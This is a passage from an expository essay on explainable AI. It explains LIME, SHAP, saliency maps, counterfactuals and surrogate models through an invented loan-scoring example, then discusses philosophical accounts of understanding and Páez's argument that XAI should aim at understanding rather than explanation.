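# Understanding as the Goal of Explainable AI: Pragmatic and Naturalistic Accounts

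## Opaque models and the proposal to aim at understanding

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for making AI models and their outputs intelligible to people. Most of these models come from machine learning, in which a training procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit many past cases well, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Banks use such models to score loan applications, doctors to support diagnoses, and courts to estimate who will reoffend. In the XAI literature, a *decision* is any single output of a model, such as a prediction, label or recommendation. A model's *stakeholders* are the people who build, operate, oversee or use it, and those its decisions affect.

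A model is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine Thinks*, traced opacity to secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity. A company or a state may keep a model's workings secret. Even public code is opaque to people who cannot read it. Complexity can make a model opaque to experts as well. A deep neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and sends on a signal, and by 2022 the largest networks had hundreds of billions of connections. Their developers know how a unit works, how the units connect and how training set the weights. But Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that in a sense they still do not know why the network does what it does.

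These sources of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and teaching or a plainer account can make up for missing expertise, but neither enables a person to follow a model with billions of weights. Opacity also depends on the person, since a formula that a bank's analysts know by heart may be entirely opaque to its customers.

### A refused loan

An invented example makes the main XAI methods easier to compare. A lender computes a hidden score by multiplying an applicant's income, in tens of thousands, by their years of credit history, and approves applicants who score 10 or more. An applicant with an income of 20,000 and three years of history, the point (2, 3), scores 6, so the lender refuses the loan.

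The model here is opaque only because its formula is secret, so a reader who knows the formula can check what each method gets right. Real models may have hundreds of inputs and no formula that fits on a line.

Most of the methods give *post hoc* explanations: a separate procedure produces an account of the model, or of one decision, after training has finished. (Some researchers would rather use a model simple enough to follow directly, and others study a network's internal parts by intervening on them, which is the work of mechanistic interpretability.)

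### How the main methods work

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that someone builds to approximate an opaque one, either everywhere (a global surrogate) or only near one case (a local surrogate). The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs no access to the model's insides, only the chance to put inputs in and read outputs off. Suppose an auditor can do this with the lender's score. The steps are then:

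1. Perturb the input. The auditor generates many variants of the refused applicant, such as (2.1, 3), (2, 3.2) and (1.9, 2.9).
2. Query the model. The lender's system returns a score for each variant, in these cases 6.3, 6.4 and 5.51.
3. Weight each variant by its closeness to the real applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues use the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
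4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results by minimising the squared error, with a cap on the number of features so that a person can read the answer.

With variants spread evenly around the applicant, the fitted line comes out close to

$$\text{score} \approx 6 + 3(\text{income} - 2) + 2(\text{history} - 3)$$

Calculus gives the same line directly. The score is income times history, so its slope with respect to income is the applicant's history, 3, and its slope with respect to history is the applicant's income, 2. Near this applicant, another 10,000 of income adds about three points and another year of history adds about two. The line approximates the score well only near (2, 3). A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely it matches the original model, and LIME is designed for local fidelity.

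For text and images, LIME uses cruder perturbations, deleting words or greying out patches of the picture. This is often enough to expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. The influential words in one explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure. The choice of perturbation also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal the reason, because the tone is spread across the whole image.

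*Feature attribution* methods divide the credit or blame for a decision among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed the most widely known of them, SHAP, which takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players. SHAP starts from the model's average output and accounts for the whole distance from there to the output in question. The share of feature *i*, out of the set *F* of all features, is

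$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *f(S)* is the output to expect when one knows only the features in *S*. In words: reveal the applicant's features one at a time, note how far the expected score moves when feature *i* comes up, and average that movement over every possible order.

Suppose the lender's applicants have an average income of 4 and an average history of five years, with no correlation between the two. The average score is then 20. Revealing the refused applicant's income first moves the expected score from 20 to 10, and revealing the history then moves it to 6. Revealing the history first moves it from 20 to 12, and revealing the income then moves it to 6. Income therefore changes the expected score by −10 or −6, an average of −8, while history changes it by −4 or −8, an average of −6. Together,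 these averages account for the full difference between the average score of 20 and the applicant's score of 6.

If the other applicants instead averaged an income of 3 and a history of six years, the average score would be 18, and the same calculation would give income −4.5 and history −7.5. History would become the larger cause of the refusal, although neither the formula nor the refused applicant had changed. A SHAP value is a comparison with some population, and a reader who does not know which one can easily misread it.

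Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP by proving that only one attribution of this additive kind meets three conditions: the shares sum to the output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME's explanations are also additive, but its usual weights do not guarantee all three conditions. Lundberg and Lee derived other weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. Calculating these values exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice users of SHAP rely on approximations.

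*Saliency maps* do a similar job for images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network's score for a class, such as "dog", and computed how fast that score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Plotting the size of these slopes over the picture gives a heat map. The mathematics is the same as in the lender's linear approximation, with pixels in place of income and history. A saliency map of the refused applicant would consist of the numbers 3 and 2.

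Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy. A common alternative, Grad-CAM, uses the feature maps of a late layer in the network, which are coarser but carry more information about the class. As the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, Grad-CAM averages the slopes within each channel of that layer to get one weight per channel, adds up the weighted channels and keeps only the positive part. Both kinds of map show where the relevant region is but not what it means. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) describe a map that highlights the teeth of a 20-year-old whom a model has classed as a "young adult". The map doesn't show whether the whiteness of the teeth or the smile mattered.

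A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the decision, instead of giving slopes or shares. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank tells someone with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Ideally, the explanation describes the "closest possible world", meaning the smallest change that reverses the outcome. The refused applicant at (2, 3) would have reached 10 with five years of history, with an income of about 3.33, or with an income of 2.5 and four years of history. Which of these is the smallest change depends on how much income counts as equal to one year, and the lender's formula does not settle that. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest that it will often be more helpful to offer several counterfactuals, chosen partly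 by what the person can change.

LIME, SHAP values, saliency maps and counterfactuals each start from one decision, whereas a *global surrogate* is a simpler model that approximates the original across its whole range of inputs. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an early algorithm for building one. TREPAN grows a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a classification. It fits the tree to the network's classifications instead of real outcomes, and it can generate new cases for the network to label wherever the tree needs more data. With at most 15 tests per tree, the trees gave the same classification as their networks in 86% to 96% of test cases on four data sets.

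That figure measures fidelity, not accuracy. On the heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the tree extracted from it 81.8%, and a tree that a standard algorithm grew directly from the data 71.0%. A tree for the lender would replace the smooth curve where income times history equals 10 with a staircase. A closer fit would need more steps and therefore a longer tree.

Even a high-fidelity approximation can reach the same outputs as the original model in a different way. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 methods for approximating random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, across 11 simulated settings and 67 benchmark data sets. No method was best on every criterion, and the methods that reproduced the forest's predictions most closely did not always rely on the same variables as the forest.

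### Terms without agreed meanings

The refused applicant could receive slopes of 3 and 2, shares of −8 and −6, or the advice to wait two years, and XAI researchers would call any of these an explanation. The field's other key terms were no better defined. Lipton (2016) found in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers routinely called models "interpretable" without defining the word, and that it had no formal technical meaning.

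Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which conveys useful information without necessarily showing how the model works. Transparency could mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that every part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. A person cannot always step through even a linear model, rule list or decision tree in reasonable time, and a long enough rule list or deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The training of linear models is well understood in that it provably converges to a unique solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks.

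The proposal did not settle the field's terminology. Six years later, Fleisher counted at least three current senses of "transparent": not opaque, simple by design, and open to public inspection. The lender's score is simple by design but not open to public inspection. In 2023, Longo and colleagues still listed terminology among the field's unresolved issues.

### Páez's proposal

Andrés Páez, a philosopher at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá and later one of Longo's co-authors, saw a more basic problem than vocabulary. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) argued that explanatory methods lack a well-defined goal until someone specifies what it means for a person to understand a model or a decision. Páez therefore proposed that XAI aim at understanding and treat its methods as means to that end. XAI should also relax *factivity*, the requirement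 that an explanation be true, which Páez considers impossible to meet for many machine-learning models. A surrogate model that departs from the original may still help someone understand it. Páez also argued that researchers should fit their methods to users, such as doctors and parole officers, who are not computer scientists and who differ in background knowledge, expertise and available time.

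Páez describes the project as a "pragmatic and naturalistic account of understanding", and the two adjectives describe different features of it. The account is pragmatic because how well someone needs to understand a model, and which aspects of it, depends on what that person is trying to do. If the refused applicant only wants a loan in a few years' time, it may be enough to know that five years of history would suffice. An auditor who suspects that the lender treats a whole group unfairly needs to know how the score behaves across many applicants.

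A "naturalistic" account of understanding relies on empirical evidence. It uses psychology to find out how people choose between explanations and how their background shapes what they take from a chart or a decision tree, because a designer's confidence that a display is clear does not settle these questions. An account could be pragmatic without being naturalistic if a philosopher tied the standards of understanding to people's purposes but consulted no experiments, and naturalistic without being pragmatic if psychologists measured everyone's comprehension against one fixed standard. Since neither term defines understanding, Páez draws on epistemology and the philosophy of science for the idea that a person who understands a system can reason about how it would behave if things were different.

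## Understanding as an ability

A student may learn from a reliable source that the earth is warming because there is more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The student then knows the cause, but may have no idea what would happen if emissions stopped tomorrow, or what the earth would be like without greenhouse gases. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez takes an example like this from the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, who denies that such a student understands why the earth is warming. To understand it, the student would have to grasp how a theory or model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect links carbon dioxide to temperature.

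Understanding also comes in degrees, while philosophers usually treat knowledge as something a person has or lacks. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the sun's gravity keeps the earth going round. In a classroom, the child counts as understanding why the earth orbits the sun, but in an astrophysics seminar the same child does not, even though the child's knowledge has not changed.

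Philosophers usually call what the student lacks *grasping*. They have described it as piecing items of information together, seeing how parts relate to a whole, and apprehending how the elements of something like the New York subway depend on one another. These descriptions are plausible, but they are mostly metaphors, and an examiner could not tell from them what to look for. Ability accounts instead list things that a person who grasps something can do.

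### The main accounts

De Regt argues that science needs *intelligible* theories because it aims at correct explanations, which scientists can construct only from theories they are able to use. He defines intelligibility generally as the value scientists attach to whichever qualities of a theory make it easier to use, such as simplicity, causal content or the possibility of picturing it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, sets out a more precise test. A theory, in at least one of its representations, is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without exact calculation. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

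For example, the invented lender's score is income times history. An analyst who knows this formula can see without arithmetic that applicants with no history score zero at any income, and that extra income raises the score most for applicants with long histories.

De Regt's second criterion concerns phenomena instead of theories. Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. The criterion does not require truth. In *Scientific Understanding: Truth or Dare?*, de Regt (2015) describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to predict how its target behaves, and makes intelligibility the crucial condition. Páez adopts the idea that understanding consists in skilled use, but says it hardly matters whether the means to it is called an explanation. De Regt's view supports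 Páez only in part, because it allows many forms of explanation, such as causal or unifying ones, but still requires one.

The reviewer finds the second criterion too permissive. A just-so story, made up to fit the facts, can be consistent, intelligible and in line with the evidence, yet it is hard to see why it would give anyone understanding. It is also unclear when an explanation "rests on" a theory. De Regt rules out intelligent design because its principles do not yield specific, empirically adequate explanations, yet accepts that psychology and sociology have only loose theoretical principles. De Regt also allows that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it, a conclusion most theories of explanation are designed to avoid.

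The philosophers of science Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski propose a more direct test. On their *inferential* account, a person understands something to the extent that they can draw correct "what if" inferences about it: what would have happened if things had been different, what would happen if someone changed them, and how to bring about a desired change. Kuorikoski calls this being able to "correctly situate it within a space of possibilities". A refused applicant who has been told only that five years of history would have been enough can answer one such question. Someone who understands the lender's score can also work out that an applicant with an income of 50,000 but only one year of history would score 5 and be refused.

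Alison Hills's account concerns understanding why a particular thing is so. To grasp the relationship between a fact *p* and its reason *q*, Hills says, is to have that relationship under your control. Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding: Not Know-How*, lists the six abilities that this involves:

1. following someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explaining why *p* in your own words;
3. concluding from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probable;
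4. drawing the matching conclusion *p′* from *q′* in a similar but not identical case;
5. giving the right explanation, *q*, when told that *p*;
6. giving the right explanation, *q′*, in the similar case.

Abilities 4 and 6 do the most to distinguish understanding from memory. In Hills's example, someone has read in a book that Tibbles is a cat, that she is a mammal, and that she is a mammal because she is a cat. That person has all the relevant knowledge but might still be unable to make the connection.

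For Daniel Wilkenfeld, the ability lies in what people can do with their mental representations. According to Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), Wilkenfeld's earlier view was that someone understands an object if they can make small changes to their representations of it, producing new ones that support useful inferences. His later view adds compression, so that a person who understands has a compact representation and can unpack it to answer a question. The lender's formula is a good example of a compact representation, since it fits on one line and yields a score for any applicant.

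Wilkenfeld and Ylikoski disagree about what has to be going on inside a person who understands. Wilkenfeld requires a certain kind of representation, while Ylikoski requires nothing in particular, because people judge someone's understanding by comparing performance to a standard, and any inner basis will do if the performance is correct. Observers use the performance to decide whether a person's inner model is right, not the reverse. Ylikoski concludes that this "makes understanding a behavioral concept".

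The accounts are pragmatic because they measure understanding by successful use. Páez adds fixing, improving, profiting from and gaming a system to the list of uses that show understanding, and denies that any single benchmark covers them all. Measuring understanding by use is attractive for XAI because researchers can compare two methods by what people are able to do after using each. Some of the accounts are more pragmatic than others. Hills's list is the same for everyone, whereas de Regt's criterion of intelligibility refers to a context and to the skills of the people in it. A pragmatic account can still require truth. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that understanding is factive, since a person who draws incorrect what-if inferences presumably lacks it. Páez doubts that they can keep this requirement, because many counterfactual statements cannot be checked directly, and people accept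 them only as consequences of a theory or causal model that is never fully confirmed.

### Changing standards of intelligibility

De Regt uses the history of physics to argue that intelligibility depends on context. In the seventeenth century, physicists generally held that a mechanics was intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact. Newton's theory of gravitation, in which the sun pulls on the planets across empty space, failed that standard but worked, and in the eighteenth century action at a distance became the model of an intelligible theory. Across nearly three centuries of physics, De Regt finds that causal mechanisms, metaphysical principles and theories that people can visualise each helped scientists in some periods and not in others. Kuorikoski makes a similar point about biology, where Darwin replaced fixed species-essences with varying populations and changed what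 biologists expected an intelligible account to contain.

De Regt's criterion for intelligibility stays the same throughout this story. In each period, a theory was intelligible if the physicists of the time could see roughly what followed from it. Their training changed, and with it the kinds of theory they could handle in this way. This is a better answer to the objection that one side was simply right about what makes a theory intelligible and the other wrong. De Regt's own answer, that this view would not do justice to the history of science, is weaker because people can be wrong for a century.

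Even so, the history does not fit perfectly, because De Regt's two definitions of intelligibility give different results for Christiaan Huygens. Huygens rejected attraction at a distance but could follow Newton's reasoning, both in outline and in the mathematics. The general definition treats intelligibility as a value that scientists attach to certain qualities, and Newton's theory was unintelligible by Huygens's own standard of contact action. The more precise test is whether scientists can recognise a theory's consequences, and Huygens could. For XAI, this test of what people can do is more useful. A decision tree may let a doctor see what a model will do with a new patient, while an engineer might see more from a plot of slopes, and neither has to value the other's format.

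### The opposition

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers of science thought understanding was not worth theorising about. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern study of explanation, and later J. D. Trout dismissed it as a subjective psychological state that nobody could analyse rigorously. On this view, understanding is a feeling that people have about false theories as well as true ones. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places Trout and de Regt at opposite ends of a spectrum for this reason.

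Trout is right to warn about the feeling of understanding, but ability accounts do not rely on that feeling. They judge whether a student understands the greenhouse effect by her answers to what-if questions, regardless of whether she feels nervous or finds the effect obvious. If anything, the feeling's unreliability is a reason to test people instead of asking whether they understood.

A more serious challenge comes from philosophers who agree that understanding matters but trace it to explanation. Kareem Khalifa argues that understanding something means knowing its explanations, and that understanding improves as this knowledge comes to resemble a scientist's. Michael Strevens, whose slogan is "No understanding without explanation," holds that it means grasping an explanation that sets out a phenomenon's causal history and leaves out whatever made no difference to it. On such views, abilities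 such as answering what-if questions are real but secondary, because they come from having an explanation.

Wei shows how an explanation-based view might deal with the greenhouse student. In an earlier logic that Wei builds on, a person who understands why something is so has two explanations at different levels, one of the fact itself and one of why the first explains it. The student has only the first, but could memorize the second too, and then a third. Wei's newer system allows for indefinitely many levels, but a student with a good memory could learn any finite number of them, and we would still want to know whether the student can do anything with these explanations.

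Khalifa and Strevens seem to feel this pressure. Khalifa says that even minimal understanding involves some abilities, because having a concept means being able to use it correctly. Strevens, in recent work that Stuart cites, treats grasping a property as being highly proficient in tasks related to it. So both sides agree that someone who can do nothing with an explanation has not understood it, but they still disagree about whether understanding requires having an explanation.

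Sullivan objects on different grounds, accepting that understanding why something is so involves abilities like those on Hills's list but denying that this makes it a kind of know-how. Sullivan argues from the case of a homeowner who learns from the fire marshal that a box of old 9-volt batteries sparked and burned the house down, and who tells a young daughter only that old batteries caught fire. The daughter now knows the cause, but she can't explain how batteries start fires or say whether other batteries would have done the same. Hills and others conclude that she lacks a kind of know-how.

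Sullivan replies that "ability" covers several different things. A beginner at the potter's wheel who makes a vase by luck was able to make one on that occasion, but has no reliable ability to make vases. Reliable abilities can be bodily or cognitive. Centring clay on a wheel is a bodily ability, and no number of instructional videos guarantees that a viewer will manage it. Recognising a trustworthy witness is a cognitive ability, and a detective who has it gains ordinary knowledge that something is the case. Sullivan classes all of Hills's abilities as cognitive. Following an explanation is comprehending sentences, giving one is answering a question, and drawing a conclusion is making a judgement. Being able to handle similar cases is already part of knowledge, since anyone who knows something must be able to get it right under slightly different conditions.

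This last step is doubtful. The daughter's belief about the batteries is reliable because her father is. If something else had caused the fire, he would have told her so, and she would have believed that instead. She is therefore reliable across similar cases, but she cannot reason about any of them herself. Sullivan would add that understanding comes in degrees and that the daughter has only a little of it. That may be so, but it does not show that her knowledge gave her the ability to reason about these cases.

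Researchers can test for these abilities whether philosophers classify them as know-how or as judgement, so the classification matters little for XAI. Whether understanding is only knowledge matters a good deal, because knowledge requires truth and Páez does not want to require truth for understanding. Sullivan's argument removes one reason for thinking that understanding goes beyond knowledge, but it does not show that understanding is only knowledge, since grasping might supply another reason.

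### Hard cases

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, that seems intelligent only because it has memorised an enormous table of inputs and matching outputs. A small version is easy to construct for the lender, using 200 incomes, from 1,000 to 200,000 in steps of 1,000, and credit histories of 1 to 50 whole years. A table of "approve" or "refuse" for each combination has 10,000 entries, and a clerk who had memorised it could say correctly what would happen to any of these applicants if their income or history changed.

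If any inner basis will do, as Ylikoski says, the clerk understands the lender's decisions as well as the analyst who knows the formula, which is hard to accept. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could object that the clerk recalls answers and does not infer them, but this concerns what happens inside the clerk, which the behavioural view was meant to make irrelevant. Other accounts can more easily deny that the clerk understands. The clerk fails de Regt's test because the clerk cannot see the general shape of the lender's policy without going through the entries. The clerk also fails Wilkenfeld's later test, because a table is about the least compressed representation possible.

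The difference shows up in behaviour when the questions change. If the lender raises the pass mark from 10 to 12, the analyst changes one number, while the clerk has to learn a new table. A larger table covering ten possible pass marks, with 100,000 entries, would let the clerk catch up. For any finite list of questions, some table answers them all, so correct answers to the list cannot logically rule out a table. But each new factor multiplies the number of entries, and in a rich subject the table would be too large for any person or computer to hold. Good answers to fresh questions from a large domain are therefore strong evidence that something other than a table is producing them. This supports using behaviour as a test of understanding, but not Ylikoski's stronger claim that understanding consists only in correct performance.

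The opposite problem arises with people who predict well but cannot say why. Imagine a loan broker who, after years of sending clients to a lender, can usually tell which of them it will refuse but has no idea what the lender looks at. De Regt, Khalifa and Strevens would say that the broker does not understand the refusals, because the broker lacks an explanation. On Hills's list, the broker fails at least abilities 2 and 5. On the inferential account, the answer depends on which predictions the broker gets right. Perhaps the broker has been going by age without noticing it, since older clients tend to have longer credit histories. The broker would then have picked up only a correlation, and the predictions would hold for the usual clients but fail for a well-paid fifty-year-old who arrived in the country last year. But if the broker were also right about the newcomer, and about what two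 more years of history would do for each client, it would seem stubborn to deny the broker any understanding merely because the broker cannot put it into words.

Some real people are somewhat like this second broker. Stuart discusses *expert vision*, the trained ability to see tumours in X-rays or pick out forged paintings, and counts it as understanding even when the expert does not grasp any method behind it. Stuart also cites Luana Poliseli's four-year study of ecologists, which found that researchers often developed the relevant skills before anyone had made the method explicit. Sullivan likewise accepts that a person might understand something without being able to put the explanation into words. Requiring a spoken explanation therefore seems too strong as a general condition for understanding, though it may be reasonable in particular roles, such as that of a doctor who has to justify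 a treatment to a patient.

Finally, a person may understand something and be unable to act on it. The refused applicant might see exactly how the lender's score works but be unable to earn more or make time pass faster. If understanding required success in using the lender's system, the applicant would not understand it, which is absurd. The inferential account avoids this because it requires only that a person can tell what would bring about a change. Sullivan makes the same point with pottery. Someone can understand why the clay has to be centred before the walls go up without being able to centre it.

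A person who is asleep, gagged or paralysed can still understand something, even though they cannot tell anyone about it. A distinction that Sullivan takes from the epistemologist Ernest Sosa helps explain why. To exercise a competence, a person needs the skill, must be in the right shape to use it, and must be in the right situation. A sleeping potter is in no shape to make a vase but still has the skill. Understanding can likewise persist when a person has no chance to show it. A person may therefore fail a test of something they understand, for example because the test was in the wrong language or they had only ten seconds to answer.

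### Do AI systems understand?

If understanding is an ability that tests can reveal, then AI systems that pass the tests would seem to understand. (Whether people understand those systems is a separate question.) Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) accept this without reservation in *Understanding Understanding*. They follow the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that the whole content of a concept lies in its conceivable practical effects, and conclude that looking inside an agent for what understanding "really is" adds nothing to what the agent's answers show.

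Their definition needs a *scope*, which is a set of questions *Q* with a probability distribution over them, and a scoring function *S* that gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1. An answer with a mark of 0 is "ridiculous". An agent understands the scope if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,[S(q, \text{ans}(q))] \ge PG \quad\text{and}\quad P_{q}\,[S(q, \text{ans}(q)) = 0] \le RID$$

where *PG* is a passing grade, perhaps 0.7, and *RID* is a very small limit on ridiculous answers. To be 95% sure of no ridiculous answer in a test of 100 questions, for instance, the rate must be about one in 2,000. "I don't know" is a legitimate answer, a bad one to "What is 1 + 1?" and an excellent one to a question that nobody can yet answer.

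The second condition covers absurd answers, which average scores can hide. People readily forgive a colleague for not knowing something, but one absurd answer makes them wonder whether the colleague understood the rest. An agent that gave ridiculous answers 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 random questions without giving one, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend asking around 10,000. If marking each answer cost ten dollars, each test of a new model would cost about $100,000.

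They propose to reduce the number of questions needed by asking for explanations, meaning procedures that apply to many questions at once. Suppose half of a scope is multiplication and half literature, and the agent gives a correct procedure for multiplying. The examiner can then spend every question on literature, and for estimating the average mark, each of these can be worth as much as four questions drawn from the whole scope. But they openly assume that the agent used the procedure it gave and would use it reliably every time. Both assumptions are about how the agent produces its answers, which their definition had set aside. An examiner could check them by asking more questions, but that would undo some of the reduction. They also count looking something up in a precise table as a procedure, so Blockhead would pass under their definition even if the examiner asked for explanations.

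In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, did not understand any nontrivial domain, because they were unreliable and occasionally ridiculous. This judgment applied to the models of the time. A later model could meet their definition for a given scope, and on their view it would then understand that scope.

Stuart holds that passing would not be enough. Stuart defines pragmatic understanding of a system as both having the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for one's goals and being responsible for having gained those skills in a way that deserves praise. Skills, such as reading X-rays, differ from mere abilities, such as good eyesight, in that people learn them on purpose and control their use. According to Stuart, AI systems have only abilities. Responsibility requires awareness of what one is doing and control over it,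 and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is not aware of what a protein is. Stuart adds that without the responsibility condition, calculators and telescopes might also count as understanding things.

AI can still *promote* understanding on this account. Scientists who learn to work with AlphaFold acquire new skills, and a laboratory that uses it gains understanding of protein folding by combining the program's abilities with the skills of the laboratory's members.

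Stuart adopts the premise that AI systems cannot be responsible as the majority view among philosophers of AI and does not argue for it, so the conclusion is only as strong as that view. The requirement that understanding deserve praise is also questionable. Two radiologists might read X-rays equally well and answer the same what-if questions, one after years of effort and the other with hardly any. Stuart can say the second has a "deviant" kind of understanding that earns no praise, but then it is unclear why an AI system could not have that kind too. Nor is the requirement needed to exclude calculators, which give correct sums but cannot answer what-if questions about anything else or explain a step. They would already be excluded by the inferential account or Hills's list.

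In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for understanding inside the network, an approach that Leyton-Brown and Shoham reject. They take understanding to mean apprehending connections, and distinguish three levels at which a network might do so. In *conceptual* understanding, the network has a single internal representation that responds to many descriptions of one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. In *state-of-the-world* understanding, it connects such representations into facts and may keep them up to date. In *principled* understanding, it has found a rule that unifies many facts.

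Their evidence for the second level comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It almost always produced legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training, which accounts for a quarter of all possible games. They then trained a second program to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they altered the activity so that it represented a black disc as white, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, which showed that it was using the representation to select its moves.

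The third level again involves the lookup table. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data, so it was soon perfect on those and poor on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation. Turning by 55/113 of a circle and then by 71/113 makes one full turn and 13/113 more, which gives the answer, 13. To check this, they tested the network with the parts that carried out the rotation disabled, and then with only those parts working.

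A behavioural test could also have detected the change, since performance on unseen sums jumped, but it would not have shown how the change came about. The rotation mechanism formed gradually while the network still held the memorised answers, and test accuracy became perfect only as the network lost them.

Beckmann and Queloz think that large models generally use memorised text, rough shortcuts and real structure side by side, and that they differ from human minds in this respect. They do not conclude that the models understand as people do. The findings also do not prove that understanding *is* a matter of internal structure, because Beckmann and Queloz assumed this from the start. But the findings give even a strict behaviourist a reason to examine a model's internal workings. Near the end of a game, Othello-GPT appears to rely less on its internal representation of the board and more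 on simpler shortcuts, which may be enough when few moves remain. A high average score would not reveal this switch, and the model might answer the next question using a different mechanism from the one that produced the score.

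## Whether an opaque model can be explained in the scientific sense

Páez thinks XAI should aim at understanding because explanation, as philosophers of science use the word, is usually out of reach for opaque models. The main argument of *The Pragmatic Turn* has five steps:

1. A scientific explanation must be true.
2. Nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque model's decisions.
3. So XAI cannot aim at explanation in the scientific sense.
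4. People can understand something without having an explanation of it, and without everything they rely on being true.
5. So XAI should aim at understanding.

Step 1 is the factivity requirement, Hempel's condition that both the *explanandum* (what is to be explained) and the *explanans* (what explains it) must be true. Chemists once said that things burn by releasing a substance called phlogiston. Because phlogiston doesn't exist, they had not explained burning, however satisfied they were. Páez accepts this requirement and adds that a true explanation requires access either to the inner workings of the thing being explained or to all the causes and probabilities that bear on it.

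According to Páez, opaque models block this access. Someone can examine a network's training data and all its weights and still be unable to trace a particular success or failure to a path through the hidden layers, those between input and output. A developer can truthfully explain the model's general design and purpose, but that does not tell an applicant why the model refused their loan.

To support step 4, Páez uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of a mechanical model of the solar system, which can show someone why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, even if that person could never put the explanation into words. But Khalifa, Strevens and de Regt all hold that understanding requires an explanation. If they are right and step 2 is true, nobody can understand opaque models either, and the argument undermines its own conclusion. Step 5 also needs more support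 than steps 3 and 4 give it, because XAI could aim at something else, such as proven reliability or simpler models.

Páez gives two further reasons for the change. The first is that people differ in background and interests. A physics student can hope to master the field's best explanations one day, but nobody expects a parole officer to become a computer scientist, and researchers who forget this end up building explanations for themselves. These differences are a good reason to study the people who will use an explanation, but not to give up on explanation, since a doctor can explain the same illness truthfully to a colleague and to a child.

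The other reason is that explanation alone does not produce trust. Two people may have the same accuracy figures and the same clear explanation of a decision, yet one may act on it while the other refuses because their goals differ or one has more to lose. That is plausible, but it counts equally against understanding. Páez says that a user in this position has the best possible understanding of the system and may still not trust it.

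### Complexity and explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject step 2. Their *indefeasibility thesis* is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable. Suppose a steel ball moves across a table because someone brought a magnet near it, and magnets attract iron and steel. A physicist could add the ball's starting distance, the friction of the table and the detailed laws of magnetic force. The explanation would be longer, but the movement would still follow from true laws and facts. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, because understanding depends partly on the person.

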